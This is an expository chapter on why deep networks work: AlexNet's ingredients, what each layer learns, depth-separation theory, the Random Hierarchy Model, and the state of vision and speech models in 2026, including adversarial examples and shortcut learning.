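Graphics processors made it possible to find a network's weights in a reasonable time, though they didn't directly change what a network could represent. AlexNet needed five to six days on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Cireșan's group had reported that its network ran 60 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. At that ratio, AlexNet would have taken most of a year on an ordinary processor, too long for researchers who have to try dozens of designs. The second card also allowed a bigger network, whose top-5 error was 1.2 points lower than that of a one-card version with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. But graphics processors were not indispensable, since Le and colleagues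 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Nor was hardware enough on its own, and better design could reduce the need for it. The best network in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* needed 40% less computation than AlexNet and had a top-5 error 4.2 points lower.

The remaining factor is the training methods, several of which the AlexNet paper measures separately. A small test network reached a given training error six times faster with ReLU units than with the S-shaped function then standard, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs. Scaling each unit's response by the activity of its neighbours lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, letting the pooling regions overlap lowered it by 0.3, and averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image lowered it by 1.3. Together with the 1.2 points from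 the second card, these reductions total 4 points, less than half of the 8.7 by which AlexNet beat the best published result on the 2010 images. Such effects aren't strictly additive, but evidently no single method explains the win.

Two other methods kept the network from memorising its training images. One was to train on random crops, mirror images and slightly recoloured copies of each photograph. The other was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. The paper reports "substantial overfitting" without dropout, and the same without the crops and mirror images. These may have been the most important training methods, but the paper gives no error rates for training without them.

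Deep networks turned out not to need unsupervised pretraining, which many people had thought essential. In the years before 2012, researchers often trained a network one layer at a time, without labels, before using backpropagation on the whole network. Seide and colleagues found that this pretraining helped most with two hidden layers and less with each additional layer, and that a simpler procedure with labels worked slightly better. AlexNet's main design did not use unsupervised pretraining, although Krizhevsky and colleagues still expected it to help.

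Perhaps the most informative comparison is between AlexNet and the YouTube network. Both research teams tested their networks on the 2009 version of ImageNet, which had about 9 million images in 10,000 categories, and both used half of the images for training. The YouTube network, built by Le and colleagues, was right 19.2% of the time with its YouTube training and 16.1% without. A slightly deeper version of AlexNet was right on its first guess 32.6% of the time. The two teams split the images differently, but that can't account for such a large gap. Both networks learned their features from pixels, and the less accurate one had a billion weights to AlexNet's 60 million, so evidently neither learned features nor size was enough by itself.

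The designs differed in many ways, so no one can say for certain which difference mattered most, but an obvious candidate is that AlexNet reused each filter across the whole image, while the YouTube network had to learn separate filters for every location. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that even ImageNet is too small to specify the task of recognising objects completely, so a network needs some built-in knowledge to make up for the missing data. They supplied it by reusing filters and by training AlexNet on cropped and recoloured copies of images, which taught it to disregard position and lighting. SIFT's cells and its final division served the same purposes. Human design had moved from the features to the architecture and the training data, where it put much less restriction on what the network could learn.

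Over the next year or two, the vision community switched to deep networks. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, better hardware, more layers and many technical advances had cut the networks' error rate to about a third of its 2012 level by 2015.

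## Why does training many layers produce useful features?

The speech and ImageNet results showed that deep networks could learn better features than engineers had designed, but revealed little about what those features were or why gradient descent should find them. Researchers have since examined trained networks and found a rough progression from edges to objects. The theory is less complete. It explains fairly well why many layers should help when data is built from parts, but some shallow networks have done better than it suggests they should.

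### What the layers respond to

The filters in a network's first layer are easy to inspect because their weights form small pictures. Later weights apply to the outputs of other units, so they are hard to interpret by looking at them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced the responses of units in these later layers back to the pixels. They gave a photograph to a network much like AlexNet, picked one strong response, and set every other response in that layer to zero. They then sent the remaining value back towards the pixels through the same filters in reverse. Pooling had kept only the largest of several neighbouring responses, so they recorded where each of these had been and put the value back there. The result is an image of whatever in the photograph made the unit respond.

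They repeated this for the nine photographs that activated each feature most strongly. In one case the nine seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the feature was responding to the grass behind the objects. Zeiler and Fergus also trained a simple classifier on each layer's features, using photographs from Caltech-256, a separate collection with 256 kinds of object.

| Layer | Typical responses | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
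|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges and patches of colour | 24.6% |
| 2 | Corners, combinations of edge and colour | 39.6% |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh and printed text | 46.0% |
| 4 | Parts, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs | 51.3% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 65.6% |

The last hidden layer, the seventh, reached 71.7%. These scores are better evidence than the pictures because they measure how useful each layer is for a task the network did not train on. The features evidently came from the ImageNet photographs and not from the architecture alone, because on the smaller Caltech-101 dataset the ImageNet features scored 86.5%, while the same network trained there from scratch scored 46.5%.

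The pictures have two weaknesses. According to *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), each reconstruction depends on the photograph that produced it and doesn't directly show what the unit has learned. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls their interpretation subjective because it usually rests on what the method's inventors see in their own images.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection with a score. They gathered images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to particular objects, parts, materials, textures and so on, 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit, they highlighted the places where its response was in the top 0.5%, then measured how well those places matched each concept:

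score = pixels in both the highlighted area and the concept ÷ pixels in either

A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of only 80 pixels gives a score of 80 ÷ 1,920, or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, so the account of the early layers is less reliable.

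Bau and colleagues also tested whether labelling a single unit is meaningful. Suppose one unit responds to dogs with strength d and another to wheels with strength w. Replacing them with two mixed units, (d + w)/√2 and (d − w)/√2, loses no information, because adding or subtracting the mixtures recovers the originals. But neither new unit detects dogs or wheels alone. When they randomly mixed all 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer in this way, without losing information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So training tends to give recognisable concepts their own units. A network doesn't need this arrangement to be accurate, however, because the next layer could undo the mixing and produce the same answers.

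The features a network learns depend on its task. Networks trained to recognise places, such as kitchens, developed more object detectors than networks trained to name objects, perhaps because the objects in a room help identify it. A network trained to colour greyscale images developed almost no colour detectors. These results are what we would expect if gradient descent builds whatever features reduce the loss.

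The most detailed study, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), traced the weights between units in an image network called InceptionV1. Some of its early units respond to curves at particular angles. To check this, Olah and colleagues generated images that maximised each unit's response, collected the photographs that activated it most, and rotated those photographs until the unit for the next angle responded instead. They also wrote the weights for a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how the learned detector worked, and it behaved much like the learned one.

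Higher layers assemble such pieces into objects. A car unit responds to windows above wheels. The network has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right, which suppress each other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found this arrangement, because a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

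The progression from edges to objects describes many units, but many others are harder to describe. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The next layer also spreads the car unit's output across several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this "superposition" and suspect that it saves units. Because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, a later layer can usually distinguish the two. If superposition is common, a method that labels one unit at a time will miss much of what a network represents. Olah and colleagues also say that they have only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same features, and that other researchers suspect that apparent object detectors respond mostly to texture.

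### What one hidden layer can and cannot do

Depth is not necessary in principle. The result that a big enough network can approximate any continuous function holds even with a single hidden layer, and in 1989 George Cybenko proved the same for decision boundaries. It is easy to see why one layer is enough when there is only one input, x. Three ReLU units can make a small triangular bump:

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

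This function is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to 0 at x = 3 and stays there. A network can approximate any continuous curve as closely as one likes by adding up enough bumps of different heights.

However, the width needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, because the bumps must cover every combination of input values. If ten bumps are enough to cover the range of one input, two inputs take a hundred, and an image of only ten pixels takes ten billion.

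For some functions, extra layers avoid this cost. The easiest case to prove uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again as x goes from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

Two ReLU units can compute a function f that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. This folds the interval in half, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.4. Feeding the output into a second copy of f folds the interval again and produces two peaks. With k layers, the graph has 2ᵏ straight pieces and the network has only 2k units. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so matching the graph takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 units. For k = 20, the deep network needs 40 units and the shallow one needs at least 1,048,575. A shallow network with far fewer units can't approximate the graph closely either, because some of its straight pieces must each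 span many peaks.

This is a depth-separation theorem, and there are others for different functions. They show that a deep network can be exponentially smaller than any shallow one that computes the same function. They don't show that gradient descent could find the small deep network from a realistic number of examples, or that useful tasks resemble a zigzag. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) point out in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* that it was unclear whether such results apply only to contrived problems.

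### The Random Hierarchy Model

A learning method that relies only on similar inputs having similar answers needs training examples close to every new input. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that ImageNet's photographs vary in about 50 independent ways. Halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples would then take 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times as many examples. Networks learn ImageNet from around a million photographs, so images must have some structure that makes the task much easier.

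Cagnetta and colleagues propose that the relevant structure is a hierarchy of parts. To study it, they invented a family of artificial tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each task works like a grammar in which a rule replaces the class with a pair of high-level symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair of lower-level symbols, and so on. Each symbol has several alternative pairs, which the paper calls synonyms. In an image, "farm" might become "barn, cow" or "tractor, field", and "cow" might become "head, body". In the model, the symbols are meaningless and a computer picks the rules at random. The network must predict the class from the lowest-level symbols alone.

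Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, 8 synonyms for each symbol and 3 levels. The class becomes 2 symbols, then 4, then 8, so each input is a string of 8 symbols. That makes 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. But a deep network needs far fewer examples:

examples needed ≈ n_c × mᴸ = 8 × 8³ = 4,096

Here n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms and L is the number of levels. The formula approximates the size of the training set and is most accurate when m is large. In this case, the network can learn the task from about one in 4,000 possible inputs.

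It can do this because synonyms occur equally often within each class. With 8 symbols, there are 64 possible pairs at the lowest level. Within one class, three successive choices among 8 synonyms determine the first pair in the string, so there are 512 routes to it, or 8 for each possible pair on average. The rules are random, so in any one class some pairs get more than 8 routes and others fewer, with a typical deviation of about √8, or 35% of the average. Synonyms always get the same number because the rules choose among them with equal probability. A learner could therefore identify synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs in each class.

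The remaining problem is to detect a 35% difference despite random sampling error. With 4,096 examples spread over 8 classes and 64 pairs, each combination of class and pair appears 8 times on average, with a typical deviation of √8, which is also about 35% of the average. So the signal becomes as large as the noise at 4,096 examples. The same reasoning gives a general threshold of n_c × mᴸ examples.

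Gradient descent can use these counts without anyone programming it to. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified network that received only the first pair. In its first training step, the change in a hidden unit's response to a pair depends only on how often that pair has occurred with each class. Given enough examples, synonyms have the same counts, so the unit comes to respond to them the same way. If a network merges the synonyms at the lowest level, 8 symbols become 4, and repeating this gives 2 and then the class.

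The experiments agree with this account. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy learned the tasks from about n_c × mᴸ examples over a range of settings. For the task with 8 classes, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced pairs with synonyms and measured how much each layer's responses changed. In a trained network, the second layer was insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, the third was also insensitive to swaps one level up, and the fourth was insensitive to swaps at the top. All these invariances appeared at about the same training set size. On a shorter hierarchy, networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

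These results rest on strong assumptions about the data:

- Every input comes from a hierarchy in which each symbol splits into the same number of parts, in fixed positions.
- Each group of low-level symbols has only one meaning, whereas the same dark circle in a photograph might be an eye or a button.
- All synonyms are equally common, and there are no errors in the rules or the labels.
- Low-level features are correlated with the class, so that an individual pair gives some hint of the answer.

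The last assumption is essential. When Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but made every pair equally common in every class, deep networks could no longer learn it efficiently. In many of these tests the networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. So a hierarchical task is learnable only if its parts also give partial clues to the class. Real photographs probably meet this condition, since fur suggests an animal even before one identifies its head.

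The model's fit to real images is harder to judge. Cagnetta and colleagues apply the formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. With 3 levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it predicts that training requires between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But this agreement is only weak evidence, because they chose these values for seeming reasonable, without measuring them, and the predicted range is wide.

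### Learning features or reweighting fixed ones

A deep network can also be trained without learning any features. If its weights barely move from their random starting values, the output is approximately:

output ≈ starting output + sum of (change in each weight × slope for that weight at the start)

The slopes depend on the input but not on the training data, so they act as a long list of fixed features. Training only sets how much of each to use. Researchers call this the "lazy" or "kernel" regime. It is equivalent to the kernel method, an older technique that compares inputs using a measure of similarity chosen in advance. A very wide network can end up in this regime if its starting weights have the wrong scale, because tiny changes to its many weights are enough to fit the data.

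*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) mentions an earlier finding that random filters did only slightly worse than trained ones in a one-layer convolutional network. But fixed features do much worse on the Random Hierarchy Model. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks on it in the lazy regime, where features barely change, with an architecture that matched the hierarchy exactly. The number of examples the networks needed again grew exponentially with the length of the input, so depth helped only when the features could change.

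Sparse parity is a simpler task that separates the two kinds of learning. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the values at a few hidden positions. Suppose there are five positions and the label is the product of the first two. No single position helps predict the label, because the label is +1 and −1 equally often whatever value that position holds.

Now take one ReLU unit whose five weights all start at 1, in a network whose output starts near zero. The unit is active when most of the inputs are +1. Each weight's first push is proportional to the average, over all 32 inputs, of label × input × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not). This comes to 3/16 for each of the two relevant positions and −1/16 for each of the other three. So gradient descent starts by strengthening the two connections that matter and weakening the rest, which is feature learning in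 miniature. Once the network has isolated the relevant values a and b, two ReLU units finish the job:

label = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

The advantage over fixed features grows with the length of the string. With 1,001 positions, the push on each relevant weight is about 0.013, and the push on the others is 999 times smaller. In a sample of 100,000 random strings, sampling error is only about 0.002, so the two relevant positions stand out. Fixed features have to work for any of the 500,500 possible pairs of positions. The labels for different pairs are uncorrelated, so a feature that predicts one of them well is less useful for the rest. As a result, 100,000 fixed features, however they are chosen, can account for at most 20% of the variation in the label, averaged over all the pairs. A kernel method trained on 100,000 examples has the same limit, because its output is a weighted sum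 of 100,000 fixed functions, one per example.

Learning features isn't enough to solve every parity task. The initial push gets weaker as the label depends on more positions, and Cagnetta and colleagues note that gradient-based methods can't learn parity efficiently in general. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) connects this to the hierarchy without clues, which becomes a parity task when it has two symbols, two synonyms and two classes.

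Sparse parity also needs only one hidden layer, so it is evidence for learning features but not for depth. The Random Hierarchy Model is better evidence for deep learning in particular, because success there required both feature learning and depth.

### Shallow networks that did well

Researchers in 2011 had good reason to doubt that depth mattered much for images. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) beat the published deep networks of the day with a single layer of features learned without gradient descent. They cut random patches of 6 × 6 pixels from the training images, evened out the patches' brightness and contrast, and removed the correlations between neighbouring pixels. They then clustered the patches with k-means, a standard algorithm, much as the older pipeline had clustered SIFT descriptors into visual words. They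 used the centres of up to 4,000 clusters as the features.

This method gives each patch a value for every feature, whereas the basic visual-word method assigns the patch to a single group. A feature's value is the patch's average distance from all the centres minus its distance from that feature's centre, or zero if the result is negative. If a patch lies at distances 2, 4, 6 and 8 from four centres, the average is 5 and the features are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The program computed these values at every position in the image, added them up within each quarter, and gave the totals to a linear classifier.

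On CIFAR-10, this system classified 79.6% of images correctly, compared with 78.9% for a two-layer convolutional network and 71.0% for the better of two networks with three layers. On NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, it scored 97.2%, just ahead of a deep network at 97.1%. Seemingly small choices had large effects. With 1,600 features, assigning each patch to a single group scored 68.6%, compared with 77.9% for the graded version. Computing the features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points.

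Coates and colleagues concluded that the number of features and the density of sampling could matter as much as the learning algorithm or the depth. That was a fair criticism of the deep networks they compared, which were small and used training methods that researchers soon abandoned. It is much weaker evidence against depth itself. The same system scored only 51.5% on STL-10, a similar collection with just 100 labelled images per category. Coates and Ng, in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, then stacked several layers of simple unsupervised features and reached 82.0% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on STL-10, so depth helped even this kind of method. By 2016 Urban and colleagues had trained a single deep network to 92.8% on CIFAR-10. (Other ways to learn features without deep networks have their own history.)

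Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, raised a more fundamental objection. They first trained deep networks on TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings, to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. Then, without the labels, they trained a network with one hidden layer to reproduce the deep networks' scores for every possible answer. These scores contain more information than a label because they can show, for example, that a sound labeled "b" was nearly a "p" and nothing like an "s".

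| Network | Trained on | Parameters (millions) | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Labels | 12 | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, much wider | Labels | 180 | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | Labels | 12 | 21.9% |
| Convolutional, with three further hidden layers | Labels | 13 | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks, averaged | Labels | 125 | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer | Scores of the nine networks | 12 | 21.6% |
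| One hidden layer, much wider | Scores of the nine networks | 180 | 20.0% |

The shallow network with 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when it learned from labels and 21.6% when it learned by imitating deep networks, slightly better than a network with three hidden layers and about as many parameters. The architecture and recordings were the same, so the shallow network could represent the better solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Ba and Caruana suggest that depth may help partly because it suits present training methods, and that a better algorithm might train accurate shallow networks directly. They had no such algorithm, and their shallow network needed deep ones to learn from. Its inputs were also hand-designed speech features, which replaced some of the processing that early layers would otherwise do.

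Shallow networks had a harder time imitating deep ones on images. On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana found that networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so they gave the shallow network one convolutional layer. Training it to imitate deep networks cut its error rate from 21.8% to 14.2%, but the deep networks had an error rate of 11.0%. According to Urban and colleagues, the shallow network also had 30 times as many parameters as one of those deep networks.

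Urban and colleagues, who included Caruana, returned to the question with stronger deep networks and a limit on the size of the imitators. They averaged the outputs of 16 networks, each with eight convolutional layers, and reached 93.8% accuracy. They then trained imitators with 1 million to 31.6 million parameters and different numbers of layers, using an automatic search to find good settings for each. The imitators could be shallower than the originals, but none came close to their accuracy without several convolutional layers. Accuracy also rose with depth in networks of about 10 million parameters that learned from labels, from 84.6% with one convolutional layer to 88.9% with two, 91.2% with three and 91.75% with four.

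For photographs, depth seems to do more than make good solutions easier to find from labels, since imitation removed much of that difficulty on TIMIT but did not close the gap on CIFAR-10. This is an experimental result and not a proof, because, as Urban and colleagues acknowledge, a shallow network might fail only because nobody has trained it well enough. That is why they put so much effort into the search.

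## How well do deep networks perceive in 2026, and where do they fail?

The networks that won in speech recognition and on ImageNet learned from examples labelled by people. Many of the best vision networks now learn their features from images and video without labels, and developers train a small component on labelled examples when they need a particular kind of answer. These networks recognise objects about as accurately as networks trained on billions of labelled photographs. They are also less prone to some weaknesses that researchers documented in the 2010s. But tiny deliberate changes to an image can still fool vision networks, and the chatbots tested in January 2026 did badly on puzzles made for young children.

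### Learning by matching views

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters by self-distillation, in which a network learns from a slowly changing copy of itself. Each training step goes like this:

1. The program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from a photograph.
2. One copy of the network, the student, processes all the crops. The other copy, the teacher, processes only the large ones.
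3. For each crop, the network outputs scores for about 256,000 categories. These have no names, and training settles what they respond to.
4. The loss measures how far the student's scores for one crop are from the teacher's scores for a different crop of the same photograph.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the student. The teacher's weights then move a tiny fraction of the way towards the student's.

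Suppose the student sees a small crop containing only a dog's ear, and the teacher sees a large one containing the whole dog. The student can match the teacher's scores only if its features for the ear suggest a dog. The two copies would also match if they gave every photograph the same scores. DINOv3 prevents this by spreading each batch of photographs over many categories and penalising features that crowd together. A second loss trains the student to predict the teacher's output for 16-pixel patches hidden from the student, so that each patch gets useful features.

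The main difficulty was with the patch features, which matter for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Accuracy at naming whole images kept rising during training, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps because patches that showed different things had come to have similar features. Siméoni and colleagues' remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the student with an earlier version of the network that had better patch features. It measures the similarity of every pair of patches in both versions and penalises the squared differences. If a patch of sky and a patch of roof had a similarity of 0.1 in the earlier network and 0.6 in the student, that pair adds 0.25 to the loss. The features can change freely as long as the similarities recover. Gram anchoring raised the segmentation score on ADE20k, a standard set of scenes, from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from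 88.2% to 88.0%. It may not work as well everywhere, since *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its effects vary with the size of the model and the network used as a reference.

DINOv3 learned without labels, but people influenced its features by choosing the data. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion public Instagram images and selected about 1.7 billion that covered visual concepts evenly. They added images resembling those in standard datasets and used ImageNet's own photographs for a tenth of the training. In a shorter trial, a model trained on the full mixture scored 87.0% on identifying plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unselected images.

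### Predicting the hidden parts of a video

A network could also learn by filling in missing parts of a video pixel by pixel, but many pixels are unpredictable. No amount of training will let a network predict where every leaf on a tree will be. In 2022, LeCun, who doubts that LLMs can lead to human-level intelligence, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the features of the missing parts rather than their pixels.

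Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this to over a million hours of video. They cut each clip into blocks two frames long and 16 pixels square, then removed some of the blocks. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into features. A second network, the predictor, receives those features and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the features that belong there. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, like DINOv3's teacher, processes the complete clip and supplies the answers:

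loss = average of |predicted features − slow encoder's features| over the missing blocks

If a ball rolls across a carpet and the middle of its path is missing from the input, the predictor can predict roughly where the ball is. It can't predict the exact tufts of carpet beneath, so features that record the tufts only add to the loss. Training therefore favours features for the predictable parts of a scene.

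An encoder that output zeros for every clip would bring the loss to zero. To prevent this, gradient descent adjusts only the encoder and the predictor, while the slow copy's weights gradually follow the encoder's. Even so, *OmniRAS* (2026) points out that the loss can fall without the features improving, because the network produces its own targets. Researchers therefore have to judge the features by how well they work on other tasks.

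The usual test is to freeze the network and train a small classifier on its features. Siméoni and colleagues did this with two collections of short videos. Recognizing the actions in Something-Something v2 depends mostly on how things move, while in Kinetics-400 the objects and setting often reveal the action.

| Frozen network | Learned from | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
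| DINOv2 | Images | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| DINOv3 | Images | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| Perception Encoder | Images with captions | 70.4% | 88.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video and images | 75.4% | 84.3% |

V-JEPA 2 handles motion better than appearance. Assran and colleagues report a score of 77.3% on a motion test. They also used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a new predictor of the results of an arm's movements. Arms in two laboratories used it to plan towards a picture of the goal and successfully picked up and placed objects, although none of the training video came from those laboratories.

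DINOv3 does well on still images. Its frozen features gave 88.4% on ImageNet, compared with 89.5% for a network with 22 billion parameters that learned from billions of labelled images, though the two tests differed slightly. A detector built on the frozen network scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects, which was the best result at the time. DINOv3 is also much better than caption-trained networks at recognising the same building again. On a test with Oxford landmarks it scored 60.7, while Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, two of the strongest caption-trained networks, scored 32.7 and 25.1. ImageNet features lost to SIFT on this sort of task in 2014. Captions seldom describe what distinguishes one Gothic tower from another, which may be why networks trained on them do badly on this task.

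*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in V-JEPA 2, which applies its loss only to the missing blocks. Nothing in that loss directly requires the features of a visible block to record what the block contains. The new version applies the loss to visible blocks too, and at several depths of the encoder.

### Outlining anything a person can name

Labels still matter for connecting features to words. The network in *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in a photograph or short video. Earlier versions of Meta's Segment Anything Model needed a click or a box for each object. For the training set, the network proposed outlines, language models checked many of them, and people corrected the difficult cases. This produced 52 million outlines for 4 million different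 phrases.

The main score is the product of two others, one for how well the network judges whether the named thing is in the picture (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) and one for how well it finds and outlines the objects (out of 100). SAM 3 gets about 0.82 and 66, for a main score of 54.1. The best earlier system scored 24.6. People get 0.94 and 77, for a main score of 72.8. They fall short of 100 because annotators disagree about what a phrase covers. Much of the improvement in judging presence came from training on phrases for things that were plausible but absent. In a smaller experiment, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the presence score from 0.44 to 0.68.

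Video is harder. On three sets of clips, SAM 3 scored between 30.3 and 50.8, and people scored between 53.1 and 71.2. SAM 3 is fast, taking 30 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor to process an image with more than a hundred objects.

### Speech since 2011

The network that started the shift to deep learning in speech recognition got 18.5% of words wrong on recorded phone calls. By 2017, Microsoft had reduced the error rate to 5.1% on a similar benchmark. Estimates of professional transcribers' error rates ranged from 5.1% to 5.9%, depending on who measured them and how carefully the transcribers worked.

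Speech networks can also learn from unlabelled recordings. In 2020, Alexei Baevski and colleagues introduced wav2vec 2.0, which hides stretches of a recording and learns to pick the right representation for each gap from a set of alternatives. After training on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech, it needed ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach an error rate of 4.8% on clearly read audiobooks. This matters most for languages with few transcripts. In 2025, Meta released a system for more than 1,600 languages and reported that it got fewer than one character in ten wrong for 78% of them.

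Overall averages hide some serious failures in speech recognition. When Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems in 2020, the average error rate was 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. In a later study of OpenAI's Whisper, Koenecke and a different group of colleagues found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. A deep network that has learned which words tend to follow others can produce a fluent sentence when nobody is speaking, and that is harder to notice than a garbled word.

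### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify almost any photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These altered images are called adversarial examples. In the best-known case, from 2014, a network labeled a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence, but labeled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence after researchers added a faint pattern.

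An attacker leaves the weights alone, uses backpropagation to find the slope of the loss for each pixel, and moves the pixels uphill:

new pixel = pixel + ε × sign of ∂E/∂pixel

Here ε limits how much each pixel can change. It can be tiny because an image has so many pixels. For example, a unit might have 150,000 inputs between 0 and 1, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the inputs with positive weights by 0.004, about one step of brightness, and lowering the others by the same amount increases the unit's weighted sum by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by only about 0.015, which is why a network can tolerate noise and still fail under attack.

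The faint patterns that fool a network sometimes carry real information about what a picture shows. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a network gave the wrong answer, relabelled each picture with that answer, and trained a new network only on these pictures. A picture that looked like a dog might have the label "cat". The new network still classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must have been features that help to identify cats, even though people don't use them.

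The most reliable defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Many other defences failed as soon as someone designed an attack for them. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues defeated seven of nine recently published defences, six of them completely. On CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, ordinary networks score close to zero under a standard attack, while the defended networks of 2017 classified about 46% of images correctly. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74%, and they estimated that people would score about 90% on the same altered images. The problem is therefore partly solved for small images and one kind of change, though the solution takes a lot of computation. Newer systems have the same problem, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) targets the type of model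 that SAM 3 introduced.

### Texture and other shortcuts

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture. They made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet did so only 22% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of many artworks, which made texture useless as a clue. The same kind of network, trained on those pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time.

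The architecture could evidently use shape, but little in the training data required it to. Katherine Hermann and colleagues later found that training on random crops, one of the methods that made AlexNet work, makes networks rely more on texture, presumably because a crop often cuts off an object's outline. Scale has also helped. In 2023, the network with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time without training on any repainted images.

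Texture is one example of a shortcut, a clue that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. In a more worrying example from 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The networks often did worse on X-rays from a hospital that had not contributed training images. A network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others, so a network can lower its loss by recognising the hospital. Larger models and more varied data remove particular shortcuts, but nothing in gradient descent favours signs of the disease over signs of the hospital if both predict the label.

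### New photographs of the same things

A network might also have adapted to one particular test. To check, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the networks barely changed, so the gains from years of competition on the old photographs did not come simply from memorisation. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that most of the drop came from a subtle bias that made the new pictures harder, and that only about 3.6 points remained unexplained. But trained people scored the same on both sets in a study by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, so difficulty cannot explain the whole drop.

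In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues created a tougher test, ObjectNet, by paying people to photograph household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet.

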